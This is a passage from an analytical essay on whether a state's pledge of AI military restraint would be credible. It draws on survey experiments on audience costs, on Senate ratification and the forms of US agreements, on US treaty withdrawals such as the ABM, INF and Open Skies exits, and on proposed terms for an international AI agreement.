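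| The United States would fight if the invasion continued | Did nothing, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same final action. Among presidents who stayed out, the one who had made a threat lost 22 points. Among those who fought, the one who had promised to stay out lost 12, so the public punished the broken promise of restraint about half as much as the unfulfilled threat.

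A president who has already made a promise must choose between keeping it and breaking it. In the table, his approval is 51 per cent if he keeps a promise to stay out and 41 per cent if he breaks it, a loss of 10 points. Backing down from a threat loses him 24 points, since his approval is 53 per cent if he carries out the threat and 29 per cent if he doesn't. If he breaks his promise to stay out and cites new information, his approval is 51 per cent, the same as if he had kept it.

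Part of the reason may be that respondents make excuses for the president. Even when the story did not mention new information, they were 8 points more likely to assume that a president had some if he went back on a promise to stay out than if he went back on a threat. Levy and colleagues also suspect that people heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", in which case sending troops later would not look like a clear breach. They suggest testing firmer wording, such as a promise never to intervene under any circumstances. Voters might punish a leader more for breaking a firmer pledge, but leaders would be more reluctant to make one.

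When a president went to war after promising to stay out, the share of respondents who thought other countries were unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points. It rose about as much when a president backed out of a threat. But respondents disapproved less of the president who broke a promise to stay out, perhaps because they were much less likely to think that president was incompetent.

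Later studies disagree on whether voters punish leaders for backing in. Quek, in *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), used a similar design and found that the public punishes leaders who break a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino, in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), repeated the experiment of Levy and colleagues in the summer of 2021 and found the usual punishment for backing out but none for backing in. They suggest that the effect may depend on the period or the context. If the effect was present in 2014 and gone by 2021, it would be a weak basis for a promise that has to last for decades.

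In all of these experiments, the president breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict in order to help the victim of an invasion. An unprovoked attack on a rival would be harder to defend, and voters might punish it more severely. The closest historical examples are also sympathetic. In his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the southern states, and less than four months later he authorised an attack on Confederate forces in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1916 on having kept the United States out of the First World War and took it into the war in 1917. Lincoln could point to the bombardment of Fort Sumter and Wilson to German attacks on shipping, so each had something like the new information that removed the penalty in the experiments.

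Patell and Guest cite a 2025 experiment by Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible, but it measured the reactions of foreigners. Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some of them also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points, which could have been due to chance. The breach did not make respondents significantly less willing to work with either government on other matters. A rival that breaks its word seems to lose credibility abroad, but the experiment does not show that its own citizens would punish its leaders.

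Voters may also care more about what a leader does than about whether he promised not to do it. Stephen Chaudoin tested this in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), a survey experiment about trade. The news that a leader's decision would break an international agreement mattered mainly to people without strong views on trade policy and had little effect on the rest. If this holds for security, a pledge of AI restraint would matter most to voters who had no opinion about attacking the rival, and many people do have opinions about attacking a major rival.

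### A president who attacks anyway

Suppose a president pledges that the United States will never use AI to carry out a disabling cyberattack on another country. Two years later he orders one, and it shuts down a rival's air defences and military communications for several weeks without any American deaths.

Voters might not find out for a long time. The attack would probably be classified, the government could deny it, and the rival might say nothing to avoid admitting how badly it had suffered. If the rival did accuse the United States, voters would have to choose between an adversary's account and their own president's. Something like this happened with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and in June 2012, five months before the presidential election, David Sanger reported in the New York Times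 that President Obama had ordered cyberattacks on the plant. Some of the loudest criticism, from Republicans such as Senator John McCain, was that officials had leaked the story to make Obama look strong, and Obama won re-election. He had not pledged to refrain from such attacks, so the episode does not measure the cost of a broken promise, but it shows that voters can learn of a successful cyberattack years later and that much of the criticism can be about the leak.

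If voters did find out, they might not object to a breach that had benefited their country, as Patell and Guest point out. The experiments can't settle this, because Levy and colleagues deliberately left out whether the intervention succeeded and how many people died. But the president in the example would be very well placed to use the excuse that removed the penalty in their experiment. He could say that intelligence had revealed a rival weapons programme, and voters could not check the claim because the evidence would be secret. He would probably believe it himself, since a state pulling ahead in AI will keep learning new things about what its rivals might do to stop it.

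The belligerence cost gives some reason to expect more resistance. Many people dislike war, and an attack on a nuclear-armed rival would frighten them even if it succeeded. If it failed, or the rival retaliated against American cities, the president could lose far more support than in any of these experiments. Fear of either outcome might restrain a president who was unsure the attack would work. It would do less to restrain the president B worries about most, one with a decisive advantage and little reason to expect retaliation.

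The evidence on whether party loyalty would protect Donald Trump from voters' punishment is mixed. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run during the 2016–17 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally for making a threat and backing down, and that Barack Obama fared no better. Both presidents could reduce the damage by saying they had acted in America's interest. But the experiment tested threats rather than promises, and it took place before Trump had governed. Myrick's 2024 survey and Republicans' support for the war with Iran suggest that partisans are more forgiving than the experiment found.

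The two sets of results may be compatible. A retreat embarrasses a president in front of his own supporters, while an attack on an enemy may please them. If so, a broken promise of restraint is the kind of inconsistency that partisans will forgive most easily. A president's opponents would condemn it, but they probably would not have voted for him anyway.

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, breaking a promise to stay out lowered the president's approval by 10 points, but not at all if he cited new information. To combine these doubts with invented fractions, suppose the public has a one-in-three chance of learning about the attack while the president is still in office, and half of those who would otherwise object accept his explanation. The expected loss is then less than 2 points. A president might accept that loss for a trade deal, and more readily for a lasting advantage over the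 country's main rival.

The next election might also come too late to matter. A president who attacked in his first month would not face voters himself for almost four years, and his party would not face them in a congressional election for almost two. By then the attack would have succeeded or failed, and other issues would compete for voters' attention. A second-term president cannot run again. He may still care about his party, his reputation and his ability to get bills through Congress, which depends partly on his popularity. These concerns could restrain some presidents, but B cannot know in advance which ones.

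A president can also escape the cost altogether if someone else made the promise. In all of these experiments, the leader who broke the commitment had also made it, so respondents who disliked inconsistency had one person to blame. A pledge of AI restraint might have to last through several presidencies, and a successor who never made the pledge, and perhaps campaigned against it, would not be contradicting himself by breaking it.

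## Ratification by a legislature

Ratification is the formal approval that makes a signed agreement binding on the state, and in many democracies it follows a vote of the legislature. A new president may find it harder to disown a predecessor's promise if the legislature approved it. Kiesow Cortez suggests in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* that, because the record of democracies as a group is mixed, it is better to look at particular institutional features, including the number of veto players.

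### What a vote can add

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. At one, a government's negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts. At the other, they bargain with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose approval they need at home. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home a government's win-set. Two governments can conclude only an agreement that lies in both win-sets. A small win-set makes agreement less likely but, as Schelling argued, it can also strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position.

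Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which the leader means to keep it but cannot get it approved at home. Woodrow Wilson, for example, negotiated the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it. A vote to ratify removes much of the risk of involuntary defection. But B mostly fears that a stronger A will defect voluntarily, and a vote held before the power shift does less to prevent that.

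Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) makes a broader case for involving legislatures. Martin argued that a legislature with a regular role reveals which agreements the country will support, and is more likely to pass the laws and vote the money that an agreement needs. Many scholars had assumed that legislators get in the way of cooperation and that leaders do better to bypass them. Among members of the European Union, she found that governments whose parliaments supervised their negotiators closely, as Denmark's did, had better records of turning European rules into national law. But those governments also answered to a common court, and a promise of AI restraint is unlikely to be backed by one.

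How much B learns from a vote depends on how hard the vote is to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B sees a 60 per cent chance that support for restraint in A is broad. The promise has an 85 per cent chance of holding if support is broad and a 40 per cent chance if it is narrow. Its overall chance of holding is then 67 per cent, less than the 72 per cent B needs in order to wait.

Suppose two-thirds of A's legislature must approve the promise, which happens 90 per cent of the time if support is broad and 15 per cent of the time if it is narrow. After a successful vote, B puts the chance that the promise will hold at about 80 per cent and waits. If a simple majority is enough, and the vote succeeds 95 per cent of the time with broad support and 70 per cent with narrow support, success raises B's estimate only to about 70 per cent, and B still attacks. A failed two-thirds vote lowers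 B's estimate to 47 per cent. This doesn't affect A, because B would have attacked without a vote, but a state whose promise B already believed could lose B's trust if the vote failed.

Winning a supermajority can also be expensive. To win votes for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the Obama administration promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on modernising the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. A president who needed votes for a promise of AI restraint might have to offer more money for military AI, which would do little to reassure B.

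### Four kinds of American agreement

American presidents have four main ways of making an agreement with another state.

| Form | How the United States makes it | How the United States leaves it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present consent, then the president ratifies | The Constitution is silent, and presidents claim the power to withdraw alone | New START |
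| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses authorise it in advance or approve it afterwards | A president may claim the power to withdraw, but any implementing statute stays in force until Congress repeals it | The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992 |
| Sole executive agreement | The president concludes it on his own constitutional authority | Any later president can end it | The 1981 Algiers Accords, which freed American hostages in Iran |
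| Political commitment | The president or his officials announce or sign it, without making it binding in international law | Any later president can drop it without breaking international law | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

Requiring the Senate's consent makes a treaty harder to enter but not necessarily harder to leave. Congress can restrict withdrawal through separate legislation. Since December 2023, a statute has barred the president from taking the United States out of NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A treaty also does not guarantee enforcement at home, since American courts cannot apply some treaties directly.

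### Seriousness or available senators

Scholars disagree about what a foreign government can learn from a president's choice among these forms. In *The President and International Commitments* (2005), Martin argued that the choice signals whether the president means to keep the agreement. A president who does will accept the trouble of a Senate vote, so one who avoids the vote gives foreign governments reason to doubt the promise. She found little evidence in the record of American agreements that presidents used executive agreements to avoid a hostile Senate.

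Others think that presidents go to the Senate when they have the votes. Asked in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry told a congressional committee that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". About six weeks later, only 42 senators sided with the administration in a procedural vote on the deal. A treaty would have needed 67 votes with every senator present, so Obama could not have made the deal a treaty, however serious he was about it.

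An agreement's form may still affect how long it lasts. Julian Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), found that treaties tended to outlast congressional-executive agreements. However, presidents may send the Senate the agreements that would have lasted anyway, and a statistical comparison cannot fully rule this out. Oona Hathaway, in *Treaties' End* (2008), argued that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable, partly because the House, whose vote is needed for any implementing law, has already approved them.

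If the form reveals the president's intentions, B learns about one person who will leave office in a few years. If it reveals how many senators support the agreement, B learns something about later governments too, which matters more for a promise that has to survive a power shift. Polarization weakens both inferences, because senators may vote against an agreement out of dislike for the president.

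### Iran's demand for a guarantee

Iran had a particular reason to care about an agreement's legal form because President Trump had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. When the Biden administration began talks to revive it in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it. American officials replied that Biden could not bind his successors. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the Financial Times that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee. He suggested that Congress might at least issue a political statement of commitment to the deal. The same month, Senator Ted Cruz and 32 other Republican senators warned Biden that the next administration would probably tear up any agreement that the Senate had not approved as a treaty.

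With no legal guarantee available, the negotiators looked for practical substitutes. According to press reports, they discussed shielding foreign companies in Iran from renewed sanctions for a period if the United States withdrew. Iran wanted to keep its advanced centrifuges in storage so it could resume enrichment quickly. Unlike a vote in Congress, the stored centrifuges would have protected Iran even if Washington broke its promise.

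The talks stalled in September 2022, and the United States no longer offers a guarantee. It bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026. UA.News' *US Senate rejects resolution to end war in Iran* reports that in November 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution that would have required Trump to end the war or seek Congress's consent. The House had already passed it.

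Iran's demand is good evidence that a rival can see how little a president's signature binds his successors. It is weaker evidence that a vote in Congress would have produced a deal, because Iran may have been trying to extract other concessions or delay a decision by asking for something it knew Biden could not give.

### Ukraine's demand for a vote

Ukraine has more experience than most countries with American promises that Congress never approved. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine security assurances when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Washington treated the memorandum as a political commitment. In June 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky signed a ten-year security agreement, but it was an executive agreement that either side could end with six months' notice.

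In the peace talks that began in late 2025, Ukraine asked for a stronger commitment. In December 2025 an American official said that Washington was ready to send the Senate a guarantee based on Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause (Ukrainska Pravda, *US confirms it is ready to ratify security guarantees agreement for Ukraine*, 2025). Birchall (2025), in *Washington Offers 15-Year Security Guarantee to Ukraine as Part of Peace Plan*, reported that Zelensky said the offer would last 15 years and that Trump had confirmed a vote in Congress. Zelensky wanted up to 50 years. Neither government has publicly settled whether the guarantee would be a treaty, as a vote of the Senate alone suggests, or a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses would vote on.

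In January 2026 Zelensky said the US security agreement for Ukraine was "100% ready" to sign and would then go to Congress and Ukraine's parliament, according to Associated Press' *US security agreement for Ukraine is '100% ready' to be signed* (2026). Ten months later the envoy Jared Kushner was still describing conditions for an offer. In a post of 22 November, printed in Antena 3's *Jared Kushner anunță că Trump e dispus să ofere Ucrainei garanții*, he wrote that Trump would have to approve any guarantee, "subject to constitutional and congressional processes", and would do so only if wider security arrangements made it highly unlikely that Ukraine would ever invoke it. This fits the finding of Chiba and colleagues that democracies prefer promises they expect to be able to keep, although a guarantee matters most to Ukraine if Russia does attack.

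Kyiv said it had not yet seen a written commitment, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) reported the next day. On 1 December Kushner and his fellow envoy Steve Witkoff gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee their first briefing on the negotiations, according to *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing* (Kyiv Independent, 2026). Kushner said Washington was still trying to agree a common position with Ukraine and its European allies before presenting proposals to Russia. Martin's argument implies that the administration should have involved the senators much earlier, since it may need their votes.

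Infokava's *Witkoff and Kushner tell senators US never stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine* (2026) notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. If Trump submitted an agreement after January, it might therefore pass easily, though its enforcement would be less certain. UNN's *The U.S. Senate explained how Congress can secure Trump's support for Ukraine* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that American lawmakers and foreign diplomats fear Trump would find ways not to carry out new laws. He has already declined to impose most of the measures in a sanctions law against Russia.

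Ukraine wants Congress to commit the United States to fight, while a rival that fears American AI wants the United States to promise not to attack. The same kind of vote could in principle serve both purposes, since both promises need support that outlasts one president. But the United States would break its promise to Ukraine by failing to act, which makes further action by Congress valuable, whereas a president can break a promise of restraint before Congress has time to act.

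### A promise between the United States and China

After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The two leaders went further at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which quoted Xi on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control,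 though Xi's quoted words do not mention military decisions.

Neither outcome has gone to Congress, and the Shenzhen understanding is at most a political commitment. It also seems to depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

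The AI incident channel probably doesn't need a ratification vote. The United States and the Soviet Union set rules for avoiding naval collisions in a 1972 executive agreement, which lasted because both navies benefited from it. Congress might still have to pass a law to support the AI channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying the other.

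An agreement to limit military AI may fall under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, which restricts agreements that would limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless they are treaties or Congress authorises them. A president might argue that a rule about how to use a weapon does not limit armaments. He would therefore have some legal room to bypass Congress when promising never to use AI to disable China's defences, but his successor could then drop the promise.

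History suggests that the Senate will approve arms treaties with an adversary. In 1972 it approved the treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences by 88 votes to 2. President Nixon had signed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles the same day as the treaty. He sent the agreement to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution. This route needs only a majority in each house, but in the earlier example B learned less from a majority vote. A treaty on AI would need votes from both parties, because neither has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. China's legislature would have to approve it too, but Americans would learn little from a vote that the Communist Party controls.

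In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed proposal for a binding agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would limit the development of AI rather than its use. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits the largest training runs and monitors specialised chips to check compliance, though they acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. The two governments would sit on an executive council, and the parties could change the training limits after the agreement took effect, which complicates ratification. If every change needed Senate approval, the limits might lag behind the technology, but if none did, senators would be approving limits that officials could later loosen.

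The parties would also have to decide how easily either could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based the period on the time members would need to stay ahead of an outside country building a large data centre. A rival that feared the United States would instead worry about whether four months was long enough to prepare for an America no longer bound by the treaty.

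## Withdrawal: United States exits from agreements since 2002

An American president could probably give notice of withdrawal from an AI treaty without asking Congress, however long the notice period. Presidents claim the power to withdraw from treaties on their own, although the Constitution does not mention it, and since 2002 they have used it to leave agreements on missiles, surveillance flights, climate and health.

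### Why a president can leave alone

For most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually decided together whether to end a treaty. In 1846, after Congress called for ending an agreement with Britain about the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president had a duty to conform. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own authority, and over the next century acting alone became normal practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces this history and reports that most scholars now think a president may withdraw alone if international law allows it and Congress has not forbidden it.

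In Goldwater v. Carter (1979), the Supreme Court left open whether a president can end a treaty without Congress's approval. President Jimmy Carter had decided to end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them, an appeals court ruled for Carter, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought it was a political question, which judges must leave to the elected branches. Justice Lewis Powell agreed to the dismissal because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. He wrote that if Congress had done so, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

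In 2002 Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued President George W. Bush over his withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A district judge dismissed the case, Kucinich v. Bush, holding that the question was political and that the members lacked standing to sue because they had suffered no injury of their own. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval, so in practice presidents can do so.

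### The exits

| Agreement | Form in American law | Notice | When the exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None required | 8 May 2018 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Article II treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |
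| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization (WHO), first attempt | Membership under a 1948 joint resolution | 6 July 2020 | Never, because Biden cancelled it |
| WHO, second attempt | Membership under a 1948 joint resolution | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
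| UN climate convention | Article II treaty | 27 February 2026 | Due on 27 February 2027 |

The ABM Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles, so that neither could strike first and shoot down the retaliation. Either country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". When he withdrew, President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. Work on missile silos in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended, so the treaty seems to have restrained the United States until then.

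President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but not a threat to Russia's security. Before the withdrawal took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush on nuclear warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the American exit.

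Of these exits, the 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty most resembles what B fears. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit missile defences when they were evenly matched. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States left because it had more to gain from missile defences and less to fear from Russia. But it announced its exit openly, and the defences it has built since are too small to stop a large Russian attack.

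The United States could leave the Iran nuclear deal without notice because the deal was only a political commitment. Trump objected that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover ballistic missiles. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

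The United States left the INF Treaty over an alleged Russian breach. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, but NATO allies eventually endorsed it. When the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal, it also suspended American obligations immediately, and Russia did the same. About two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States tested a type of missile that the treaty had banned.

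The Paris Agreement's notice rules delayed the first US exit until the day after the 2020 presidential election. Trump announced the exit in 2017, but members could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. Joe Biden, who won the election, rejoined within a month of taking office. Trump began the second exit in the first days of his new term, and it took effect a year later, as Deutschlandfunk's *US-Austritt aus Pariser Abkommen seit heute offiziell* (2026) reported. Trump's order for the second exit treated the United States as free of its obligations as soon as it gave notice.

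Congress's 1948 resolution allowed the United States to withdraw from the WHO on a year's notice, provided that it paid its dues for the current year. Trump gave notice twice, accusing the WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic and charging the United States too much. Biden cancelled the first notice when he took office, more than five months before it would have taken effect. The second took effect after a year. The United States left owing about $260 million, and the Trump administration denied that the law required it to pay before leaving.

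On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies. The memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers minor bodies such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, but also the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments share reports of their arms transfers. Such reporting is a modest form of the openness that a promise of AI restraint would need. For UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part or pay "to the extent permitted by law". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions redundant, wasteful or a threat to American sovereignty, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

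The most important item was the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) calls a president's power to withdraw from it unilaterally "a legal gray area". The administration has since given formal notice, and the exit takes effect in February 2027 (OKDiario, *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*). Obama and Biden had relied on the convention to join the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, so a later president may find it harder to rejoin Paris. If an AI treaty provided the legal basis for later agreements on inspections or incident reporting, leaving the treaty could undermine those agreements too.

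New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either government having withdrawn. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump let the treaty lapse and called for a new one. Letting a treaty expire breaks no promise, and the other side knows the date years in advance, whereas a president can decide to withdraw at any time.

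### Two statutes against leaving

Congress tried once to slow an exit, from the Open Skies Treaty, and this is the closest test of whether a domestic law can hold an American president to a treaty. The treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In December 2019, when the Trump administration was considering leaving, Congress passed a law requiring the secretaries of state and defence to notify four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The secretaries also had to certify that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other members. Trump signed the law but said he would follow it only where this was feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers.

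On 22 May 2020 the secretaries of state and defense told congressional leaders that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. They provided the certifications required by law but said that observing the law's 120-day wait before giving notice would be contrary to national security. That same day, the administration gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. The secretaries accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019.

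If the administration had waited the 120 days, it could not have given notice until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect on 19 March 2021, two months into Biden's presidency. Biden could have cancelled it, as he cancelled the withdrawal from the WHO. By skipping the wait, Trump ensured that the exit took effect while he was still in office.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), explained why it thought the president could withdraw without observing the notice period that Congress had required. It considered reading the law as requiring only that the secretaries of defense and state try to give notice, but rejected this because the president must ensure that his subordinates obey the law. It concluded that the law therefore delayed the president himself. The office then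 argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out treaties and speaking for the country abroad, and that deciding to leave a treaty is part of both tasks. It relied on Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states. It also noted that Congress had never before passed a law prohibiting or delaying a president's withdrawal from a treaty, and took this as evidence that Congress has no such power.

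The argument is open to challenge. In Zivotofsky the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and refused to accept that the president has unlimited power over foreign affairs. The lack of earlier laws might mean only that Congress had seldom wanted to keep a treaty that a president wanted to leave. The office had taken a similar view in 1979 and 1988, but the Congressional Research Service thinks 2020 was the first time the executive branch publicly claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all.

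No court tested the argument. The office published its opinion in December 2020, a month after the exit took effect. Some members of Congress objected, but Congress took no formal action. Russia announced its own withdrawal in January 2021 and completed it that December, after Biden decided not to rejoin. The treaty was also easy to give up. In 1993 a Senate committee had judged that it would be "of marginal direct benefit to the United States", partly because satellites already did much of the same work. Congress might have fought harder over an agreement it valued more.

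Congress values NATO more than it did the Open Skies Treaty. The Open Skies law only required a delay before withdrawal, while the 2023 NATO statute bars a president from leaving the alliance unilaterally, requires 180 days' notice to Congress, and forbids spending money on withdrawal. The spending ban may have little effect on the exit itself, because sending a letter of withdrawal costs almost nothing.

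If a president gave notice anyway, Powell's opinion would help Congress, since Congress has now formally opposed a withdrawal in advance. The Supreme Court also held in 2012, at an earlier stage of the Zivotofsky case, that judges can decide whether a statute interferes with presidential power over foreign affairs. Standing is the greater obstacle. An early version of the law included a procedure for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of the Senate or the House. Negotiators removed it, but either chamber could still authorise a suit. A company that relied on simpler export rules for NATO countries might also sue, if it could show that the withdrawal had harmed it.

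The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) reported that Trump said in April 2026 he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, but he had not given notice by October. Some members of Congress evidently doubt that the 2023 law is enough. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from September that would end any move to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Neither the law nor the bill would stop a president from staying in NATO while removing troops or casting doubt on whether he would defend its members. The Week's *Trump probably can't quit NATO but he can wreck it* lists ways to weaken the alliance from within.

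Both laws concern how the United States leaves an agreement, but a restraint promise may be easier to protect with a law that forbids the conduct itself. The Office of Legal Counsel contrasted the Open Skies law with laws that rest on Congress's own powers over war or trade. A law forbidding a certain kind of AI attack could rest on Congress's power over the armed forces. It would stay in force even if the president left the related treaty, although a president might raise other constitutional objections.

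### How unusual the American record is

The United States leaves few of its agreements. The State Department's list of those in force contains thousands of entries, on matters from extradition to air traffic. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals by all countries from about 5,400 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations since 1945, and concluded that leaving was a regular part of how treaties work. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. Trump's January 2026 list of bodies to leave has a third as many entries, though many of them are not the kind of organisation that study covered.

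Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that countries were more likely to withdraw when their preferences diverged from those of other members, and when other members had already withdrawn. Nationalism, a common explanation for recent exits, was not the main factor. A state far ahead in AI could easily come to want different things from its partners, so a restraint agreement would be at risk even if nationalists never took power.

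Democracies also leave arms agreements with their legislatures' support. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack, and their parliaments approved by large majorities. Requiring a legislative vote would not have kept these countries in the treaty, and it might not keep the United States in an AI agreement if Congress believed China was about to overtake it.

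Russia has also left agreements through its own legal procedures, including, in 2023, the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Finke notes that many countries still don't recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but their objection did not prevent the test.

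Exit clauses can also make cooperation easier to begin. Helfer compares them to insurance, since a government unsure how an agreement will work may sign if it knows it can leave. An AI treaty that the United States could never leave would be unlikely to win two-thirds of the Senate. A state with no lawful way out may also be more likely to cheat, and an announced exit is less dangerous to B than a secret breach. The value of an exit clause to B depends on how much B can still do after receiving notice.

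### Exit terms for an AI agreement

Finke proposes that an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI should last five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, such as progress in protecting against rogue AI and catastrophic misuse. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific limits. Finke would impose limits on AI from the start, because the technology changes much faster.

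The administrations that left the ABM Treaty and Open Skies waited out the six months' notice those treaties required, but the Trump administration ignored the 120 days' notice that Congress had required by law for leaving Open Skies. An AI agreement should therefore include the notice period in its own text, so that it is also a promise to the other country. Even then, the notice period protects the other country only if the departing state keeps observing the limits until it ends. In 2019 the United States suspended its INF obligations as soon as it gave notice.

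Finke's four-month delay is almost exactly what Congress wanted for Open Skies, and shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. It would let almost any president complete a withdrawal within his own term. A one-year delay would give voters or a new president a chance to reverse a withdrawal begun late in a term, as happened with the WHO in 2021, but only a delay of more than four years would guarantee a presidential election before the withdrawal took effect. No government is likely to accept a delay that long for a technology that changes this quickly.

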